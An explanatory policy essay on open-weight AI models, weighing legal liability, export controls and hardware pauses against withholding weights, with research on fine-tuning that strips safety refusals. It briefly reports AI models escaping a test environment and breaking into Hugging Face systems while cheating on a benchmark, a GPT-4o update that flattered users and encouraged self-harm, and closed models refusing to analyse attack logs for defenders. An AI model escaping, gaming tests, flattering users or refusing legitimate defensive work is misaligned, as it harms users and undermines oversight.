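# Liability, hardware controls and pause options as alternatives to withholding AI weights

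## Open weights and who can hold a copy

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights as models become more useful for cyberattacks or for making biological weapons. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

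Some people who take the danger of misuse seriously still oppose restricting who may hold a model's weights, largely because restriction would leave the most capable models with a few companies and governments. They propose other controls instead, including legal liability for those who use or serve models, limits built into AI chips, a pause that governments could call in an emergency, and rules that take effect once tests find a dangerous ability. But a person who has already downloaded a model can run it without anyone's permission, so whether these controls can substitute for withholding weights depends largely on whether they can constrain that person.

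### Open and hosted models

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. Users send requests through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. The counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) defines a closed model in this way, as one that people can reach only through its developer's own interface. ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. Because the provider handles every request, it can check who its customers are, screen requests and answers, and cut off anyone who breaks its rules.

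Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it privately, change it by fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) and pass the result on. People often call such models "open source", which overstates what users receive. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because someone who has the weights can skip the expensive training that produced them.

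Most of the leading open-weight models of late 2026 come from China. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking of models with more than 150 billion parameters (roughly, the count of weights), puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first and Tencent's Hy4 second, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z AI's GLM-5.3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and models from MiniMax and StepFun rank slightly lower. The Kimi model has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.3 753 billion. Among US developers, Thinking Machines has a model, Inkling 2 Small, that ranks just after GLM-5.3 in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of a comparison without the size limit, and Nvidia publishes a large model called Nemotron 3 Ultra. The best open models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

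Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) put worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models at more than 10 billion. Other people had built over 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a report by Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. These totals are a poor measure of how many people hold a dangerous model. An earlier Hugging Face survey, reported by the business news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, found that among models of known size on the platform, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for about 1%. Far fewer people have therefore downloaded the largest models than the totals suggest, although anyone with a copy can make more.

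### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer fully withdraw the model, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page and released a corrected version, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies already on other people's machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and note that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

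Withdrawal still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make a hazardous model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A replacement works on holders who want the best available tool, but not on someone who kept the old model for its hazardous ability.

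### How long built-in safeguards last

Developers protect a model in two main ways. They add filters that screen requests and answers, and they train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Filters are separate programs, so anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training is part of the weights, so every copy includes it, but the holder can alter the weights. Fine-tuning, the ordinary way of adapting a model to a new job, can also weaken its refusals. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training without noticing, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

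The UK AI Security Institute reported that the fine-tuning techniques developers used at the time to suppress harmful abilities could be deliberately undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test so far, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some imitating innocent adaptation. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one. They scored the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were. Because tampering can also leave a model too damaged to be useful, they counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. At least one such attack pushed the harmfulness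 score above 0.74 for every model, including five versions to which other researchers had added defences against this kind of tampering.

The 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, making them hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Altering a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes much more hardware, so the experiment is better evidence of how shallow the safeguards are than of who could afford to remove them from the largest models. The experiment also measured whether the models would answer, not whether their answers would help anyone do harm. That depends on what a model knows, and removing refusals does not make a weak model more capable.

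Most people who want an unguarded model do not need to alter one themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist whose makers fine-tuned them specifically to disable safeguards. CTC Sentinel reported in July 2026 that a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse, run by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, found guardrails almost completely absent from such models. Someone with the skill has to remove a model's safeguards only once, and everyone else can then download the modified version.

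Researchers have tried for several years to train models so that later fine-tuning fails to restore harmful behaviour. They measure success by how many fine-tuning steps, or small updates to the weights, a defence withstands. Inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for only several hundred steps. Those that lasted longer tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

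Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better than refusal training. It keeps much of the dangerous knowledge out of the model, whereas refusal training leaves that knowledge in and teaches the model not to share it. Researchers from Oxford, the open research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested filtering on material relevant to biological threats, and the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) presents their result as a major advance. The UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant as defences added after training did, with no significant loss of performance. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

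This is real progress, but it has limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous material that a user gives it. Another team found that filtering made little difference when applied to gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the method. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others, because a model that knows nothing about attacking computer systems may be of little use in defending them. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and tens of dollars. It is therefore unclear whether any existing defence would delay a determined person who has a copy of the weights. Obtaining suitable training data might be a greater obstacle, but nobody has established that it is.

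### Four kinds of holder

If safeguards inside the weights are unreliable, authorities have to control the people who hold the weights or the machines they use. Some holders are much easier to find and compel than others.

The easiest holder to reach is a host or deployer that serves customers. A host runs the model on its own machines or distributes its weights, and a deployer builds a service on it. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists more than a dozen providers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including the US company Databricks. Such a business has an address, assets and a reputation. When customers use the model through a host, the host can also keep records and refuse requests, which restores some of the control lost when the weights were published.

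An identifiable organisation may instead run its own copy for its own purposes. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, an announcement of the TamperBench results, mentions hospitals among the users of open-weight models, and many hospitals have good reason to keep their data on site. Courts and inspectors can find a hospital, but there is no provider between its staff and the model, so misuse inside the organisation may come to light only if somebody there reports it or the harm becomes visible.

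Liability is harder to enforce against an anonymous person or a criminal group, who may leave no name and own nothing worth suing for. Criminals already misuse open weights. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The last kind of holder is a foreign state, or someone a foreign state shelters. The authorities may know who the holder is and still have no power over them. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues recount that Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. The licence gave Meta grounds to complain but no practical remedy. Who counts as foreign depends on where the rule is made. For a regulator in Washington or Brussels, the developers of most leading open-weight models are also abroad.

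People can also move between these groups. An employee can copy a hospital's model onto a private drive, and an anonymous user who rents computing power has to deal with an identifiable company.

### Three moments of control

Before release, a single developer controls every authorised copy of a model. It can filter the training data, test what the model can do after tampering, or open access in stages, starting with a small group. The developer has this opportunity only once for each model. Rules about withholding weights apply at this stage, and rules triggered by dangerous capabilities mostly do too. Özcan and colleagues note that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss,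 whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before publishing it.

Controlling a model while it runs requires a point where the computation can be monitored or interrupted. A host provides that point, but a private copy on private hardware has no host, so the only remaining control point is the hardware itself. This explains the interest in chips that can check or limit their own use and in an emergency pause on large-scale computing.

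After harm occurs, courts can award damages and prosecutors can bring charges. The prospect of either may deter people if they expect to be caught. But someone must first identify the person responsible, and may also have to show which model was involved and who altered it. This is difficult when many people in several countries have handled the model. Researchers are developing watermarks for weights and tests of a model's ancestry that could help. The UK AI Security Institute compares these to fingerprinting, which offenders can evade with some effort but investigators still find useful.

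### Where the idea of substitutes comes from

Much of the case for liability and a hardware pause goes back to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in favour of faster technological progress. Buterin replied the following month with the essay *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed that delaying technology does enormous harm but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He proposed a programme called d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without handing more power to a central authority.

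Buterin expressed distrust of central authority throughout the essay. He complained that too many plans to save the world give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and trust them to use it well. He had also run polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he offered. Such polls mostly reach people who already follow their author, but they show the attitude behind the search for alternatives to withholding weights.

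Critics concerned with AI safety replied that the programme assumed too much time. If AI systems more capable than people were only a few years away, they argued, building defences would not be enough, and somebody would have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin responded in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He proposed legal liability first and, if that proved too weak, a temporary cut in the world's large-scale computing power. He preferred to place liability close to the user, partly because he feared that pressure elsewhere would encourage closed models, identity checks and surveillance, which he considered harmful in themselves.

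Buterin, however, was concerned with superintelligent AI escaping human control, which he thought militaries were most likely to cause. Measures designed to prevent that may not stop a criminal from misusing a model that is already on the internet. He also called both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", reasoning that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

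## The case for withholding weights

Buterin wanted alternatives because he distrusted the few companies and governments that would hold the weights if the public could not. The case for withholding them anyway starts with the fact that, once copies exist, every other control depends on finding the person who has one, or the machine that runs it, and influencing what that person or machine does. A developer that keeps its weights secret does not need to know who the criminals are, which country shelters them or whether they fear a lawsuit, because they have no copy to run.

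The argument for withholding is stronger because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one if somebody discovers a dangerous ability. The value of waiting depends on how quickly defenders can use the time. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, fears that biological defences will take much longer. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas building defences would take years even in the best case. His concern is about future models, and he wants them tested to determine whether it is justified. If he is right, no damages award or prosecution could make up for the harm from a release.

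Withholding weights also keeps a provider between the user and the model, and the provider can fix flaws in the safeguards as it finds them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Fable 5, a hosted model launched in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model. The company also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the safeguards. When researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks, and by its own account this blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic still expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

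### Forms of restriction

The simplest form of withholding is for a developer not to publish its model's weights. This needs no law, and companies that sell access to their models have a commercial reason to do it.

A developer can also give access in stages or only to people it has vetted. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, who could use the model but did not get its weights.

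Under a release licence, a developer needs official permission before it makes a model available. The United States had something close to this by the autumn of 2026. Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

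Export controls require a licence to send a technology abroad or, in some cases, to share it with a foreigner at home. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied them directly to model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models anywhere in the world. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), but exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release could have raised the threshold. This second exemption made sense because restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally capable model. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

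### The June 2026 directive

Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the order arrived on June 12 and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

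Within hours of the directive, Anthropic ended all authorised use of two models worldwide. No developer of an open-weight model could have complied this way. But the directive was crude. By Anthropic's account, it cut off hundreds of millions of people over a jailbreak the company considered minor.

The legal basis for applying export rules to a hosted model was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses a hosted model receives only answers and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) likewise found the new position at odds with the department's consistent past practice. The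 government could reply that foreign laboratories extract a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Harvard essay finds this weak, because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. Giving a foreigner the weights themselves probably would count as a release, so the department had a stronger legal basis for controlling transfers of weights than for controlling the hosted service.

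It is also unclear how much danger the shutdown removed. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is consistent with Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), which attributes the government's reversal partly to the availability of comparable abilities elsewhere. However, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time, so cutting it off withheld abilities that nobody could get by downloading another model.

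### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that many people must pass through and that an authority can close. A public download page is a poor one, because anyone who has the file can post it elsewhere. US law does little to control such material. The Harvard essay notes that the export regulations exempt software already in wide circulation.

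Requiring a licence for each foreign download would not solve the problem. A contributor to Just Security points out that developers would have to check their customers' identities, which would end open access, and that the controls would still do little about misuse at home. Export rules would not apply to a criminal in Ohio who downloads an American model, because nothing is exported.

Controls work better before weights are published. They can target the transfer of weights that are still secret, or what a developer needs to train a strong model. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, pursue smugglers, and act against industrial-scale distillation. These measures could weaken or delay future open-weight models, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

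In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries also turned to export controls, proposing to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that the ministries distinguished between transferring a technology and providing access to it, and left some digital services outside the controls on large models. This approach is nearly the reverse of the one Washington took in June.

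Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government is better placed than the US government to stop the next one from being released, but it has not shown that it wants to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that President Xi Jinping had called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and judged that the government had yet to decide how to balance them.

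### Foreign releases and displaced users

American restrictions may achieve little if Chinese developers keep publishing weights. Just Security also published a warning that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

Supporters of withholding can answer that it still gives defenders time. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. During those months, vetted defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before criminals can download anything comparable. The gap exists partly because the leading laboratories withhold their weights,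 and it would disappear if they published every model at launch. A few months may be long enough to fix much software, but they would help much less against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. The foreign-release objection is therefore a strong argument against restricting a model no better than what is already public, but a weaker one against withholding the most capable model.

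Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He argues that restriction moves use out of view without reducing it by much. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can send their data to a foreign provider or run a small open-weight model on ordinary machines. If governments remove the open-weight option, Gomes expects some users to depend more on foreign clouds and others to turn to informal channels or to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. He thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more of this use visible, though not use by people determined to avoid oversight. He prefers wide distribution of weights combined with checks built into the hardware.

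His evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites a smuggling network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people evade rules about chips and office software, but not what happens when a developer withholds weights. Withholding is harder to evade, because a smuggler can divert a chip that a factory has made, while someone who wants an unpublished model has to steal the weights or settle for an inferior model. Restricting later releases also cannot make people who run open-weight models on private computers harder to audit, because they are already out of sight.

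Gomes is more persuasive on hosted models that customers can fine-tune. He describes research from 2024 in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised the model's safety training. Keeping the weights secret did not protect the model's refusals, but it left OpenAI able to inspect what customers uploaded, delete an altered model or shut down the service.

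### The July 2026 letter and the concentration of power

In July 2026, after some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models, technology companies publicly defended open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 25 companies signed it at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, and Microsoft later put the number above 270.

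The signatories concede the central point in the case for withholding weights, that developers cannot control them after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that depending on a few closed models is also dangerous. An attacker can breach a closed provider, a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and a handful of companies end up in charge of a critical technology. They also argue that defenders need tools as good as their attackers'. They ask the US government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

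An incident that same month supported the point about defenders. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models then refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, and Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. Vetted access to closed models might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had been approved beforehand.

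Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a company statement published three days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would miss the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Besides controls on chips and distillation, he proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepted much of what the signatories had written about competition and customer control, but they were confident that broad access favours defenders, and he thought it at least as likely to favour attackers.

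Money may explain some of this disagreement. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), chip sellers such as Nvidia profit from every additional model, whereas companies that sell access to closed models lose if AI becomes a cheap commodity. Axios also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Commercial interest does not explain every company's position, however, because Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell mostly closed models.

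The worry about power does not depend on anyone's motives. If only a few organisations hold the best weights, they decide who may use them, and a government can pressure those organisations. With the June directive, for example, officials cut off a widely used product by letter without publishing their reasons. Supporters of withholding can limit the damage by restricting only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities. A contributor to Tech Policy Press took a similar view of the letter campaign, agreeing that a ban would be a terrible idea but denying that open models should therefore be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Narrow rules would reduce the concentration of power, though some would remain for the most capable models.

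### Free speech

In the United States, a law that forbids publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. This problem arises only when the government compels secrecy, not when a company chooses to keep its own weights private.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. In the 1990s, opponents of US export restrictions on encryption won a First Amendment challenge, and weights, like encryption software, are digital files that people publish and study. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while training produces billions of numbers that people cannot read as they would read code. Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. US courts have generally expected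 officials who license speech to follow clear standards, decide quickly and submit to judicial review. These safeguards would make a release licence easier to defend in court and would rule out much of the secrecy and improvisation of the June directive.

### What a substitute has to match

Withholding weights sets a demanding standard for the alternatives. It works before release, so it does not depend on anyone noticing misuse or tracing the culprit. It also applies to everyone at once, whether a hospital, a hosting company, an anonymous criminal or a foreign army, and requires no cooperation from any of them.

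Both advantages last only while the weights stay secret and no other developer publishes an equivalent model. Withholding cannot affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a control that could reach even some of those people would be an improvement. To replace withholding for a dangerous model that nobody has yet published, an alternative would have to prevent serious harm by people who cannot be sued, inspected or persuaded.

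## The case for making users, deployers and hosts liable

Under liability rules, anyone could still download a model's weights, but people who used them to harm others, or carelessly helped someone else do so, would have to pay the victims. The prospect of paying should make people more careful, and nobody would have to decide in advance who may hold a copy. Much of the law already exists, since tort law lets people sue those who injure them even when they have no contract with each other.

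### Buterin's argument

Buterin made the case in his 2025 essay on d/acc, also circulated in translation as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*. He considered placing liability on users, deployers or developers, and preferred to start with users because they decide how to use a model. How a developer builds the model often has no clear connection with that use.

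Buterin also thought liability would stay useful longer than most regulation. Bitcoinist quotes him calling it "a very general-purpose approach that avoids overfit", meaning that it does not rely on a guess about what dangerous AI will look like. Rules based on training cost do rely on such a guess. To show the problem with them, Buterin cited DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train, and added that newer models were moving much of their cost from training to inference. A court can decide whether somebody acted carelessly without knowing either cost.

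Liability for users can influence developers even when nobody sues them. A bank or hospital that might have to pay for a model's mistakes will look for a model that makes few of them, and developers who want its business will have to build one. One objection is that many users are too poor to pay for serious harm, to which Buterin replied that "the average customer of an AI developer is not".

Pressure from customers who face liability works better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that does not mislead its clients, but little reason to pay more for one that strangers cannot adapt for fraud, because the bank would not be liable for what they did. Such pressure therefore does little to encourage tamper-resistant weights.

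Buterin accepted that someone with money must have a reason to take precautions, so he was willing to extend liability to deployers and developers. He conceded that this might not work well for open models, since users can run them without a deployer, but he expected the most powerful models to be closed, which would limit the damage. The most powerful models are still closed, but the best open ones are only months behind, and a fraudster does not need the best model. Buterin also conceded that liability would not restrain militaries, and noted that governments usually exempt their own from safety rules.

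He defended a legal system that puts more obligations on people who keep control of what they build than on people who give it up. He compared this to a tax on control, because a company that can still steer its product has to use some of that power for public purposes. The comparison fits hosted models well, because their providers can monitor and block users. But a developer can avoid the tax by publishing the weights, which is an odd incentive if the aim is to prevent misuse.

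One of his less familiar proposals would make the owners or operators of devices liable if an AI system hacked into those devices while causing a catastrophe. This avoids the problem of finding the attacker, and it gives owners and operators a reason to secure their equipment, whoever is running the model and wherever that person lives. But some of those who paid would themselves be victims of the attack, and many could do little about flaws in equipment they had bought.

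### How courts decide who pays

Negligence is the most general basis for a claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. Drivers, for example, must watch for pedestrians but need not prepare for accidents that no sensible person would predict. Courts also use foreseeability to decide how far responsibility extends, so that one careless act does not make someone pay for every remote consequence.

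Whether a precaution was reasonable depends on what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that identity checks would cost a host $200,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $10 million fraud from 5% to 1%. The checks would prevent an expected loss of $400,000 a year, so the host should carry them out. If they reduced the chance only to 4%, the figure would be $100,000, and a host that skipped them would not be negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they make the same kind of comparison.

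Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, which remain very risky even when done carefully. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to consider whether to carry on the activity at all, as well as how to make it safer.

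Product liability applies to manufacturers and sellers of defective products. In principle, the claimant need not prove carelessness, only that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many US courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is close to what they ask in a negligence case.

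A manufacturer can often escape product liability by showing that somebody substantially changed the product after it left the factory, but this defence is weaker if the manufacturer should have expected the change. Developers publish open-weight models partly so that other people can change them, and research has shown how easily people can remove the models' safeguards. A developer would therefore have trouble persuading a court that it had no reason to expect the removal.

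### A fraud committed with a modified model

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to impersonate real organisations. Somebody else fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and uploads the altered version to a public website. A hosting company runs that version for paying customers. One customer, a start-up, uses it to build a tool that makes automated phone calls. A customer of the start-up then uses the tool to call pensioners and pose as their bank, and one pensioner transfers $40,000 to him.

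The user deceived the pensioner to get her money, so she can sue him for fraud and the state can prosecute him. Just Security explains that criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty mind, and his deliberate deception meets both requirements. None of the others intended the fraud, so unless one of them knew about it, the pensioner's best claim against them is probably negligence.

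The start-up is the deployer. Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, said that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The start-up sold a tool for calling strangers, which carries an obvious risk of telephone fraud. The start-up could have checked who its customers were or blocked calls that claimed to come from a bank. But the pensioner lost only money, and US courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes a purely financial loss to a stranger. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School proposes that courts relax that limit by recognizing a broader duty of care when a model causes financial or emotional injury by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. A model that poses as a bank to obtain someone's savings seems to fit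 that description.

The host is further from the fraud and may have seen only a stream of text from the start-up. The case against it would depend largely on what it knew, and would be stronger if it had advertised the model as free of restrictions or ignored complaints. A website that only stored the altered weights would be even harder to sue. It might rely on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from most claims over material posted by other people. The law may not protect generative AI companies, as the headline above Lemley's remarks suggests, but a website storing someone else's file looks more like the businesses it was written for than they do.

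The fine-tuner deliberately removed the safeguard that would have hindered the fraud, so carelessness would be fairly easy to argue. Causation would be harder, because courts generally ask whether the loss would have happened anyway. Thousands of models without safeguards are already available, and the fine-tuner could reply that the user would have chosen another one.

The original developer could argue that two other people's choices came between its release and the loss. US courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime ends the responsibility of earlier parties, unless that crime is the very danger they should have guarded against. The developer could also argue that no available safeguard would have survived fine-tuning, but the pensioner's lawyer could answer that the developer should therefore have kept the weights private. The court would have to weigh the fraud against the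 release's benefits to other people. If the start-up had to pay, it might try to recover the money from the developer, but Lemley said that such a claim depends heavily on any fine-tuning the deploying company did. Here a stranger had done the fine-tuning, and the start-up had chosen to use the result.

Liability for intermediaries, such as the start-up and the host, works only when the wrongdoer uses one. If the user had run the altered model on his own computer, the pensioner could have sued only him, the fine-tuner and the developer, and she might not have been able to find the first two or collect anything from them.

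### The European Union's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will soon make software subject to product liability throughout the European Union. It requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's summary, the rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 therefore mostly fall under the old rules, although a substantially modified version released later can count as a new product.

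The new directive makes it easier to sue over complicated technology. A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. Companies cannot use contract terms to exclude their liability to injured people, and national governments cannot cap it.

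The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not by itself create liability. If a business then builds it into a commercial product, anyone the product injures can sue the business but not the volunteers who wrote the software. This is close to Buterin's preference for placing liability near the final use.

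The exemption probably does not cover every open-weight model. A company that gives away weights can still be acting commercially, for example if it does so to attract customers to its cloud service. The directive also describes free and open-source software as software that anyone may run, copy, study and change. A licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta's forbade military use, may not meet that description. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers releases by companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia.

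Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. EU or national product safety rules can set a different test. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals clearly increases a hazard, but it might not meet the first condition if the developer had listed this possibility in its risk assessment.

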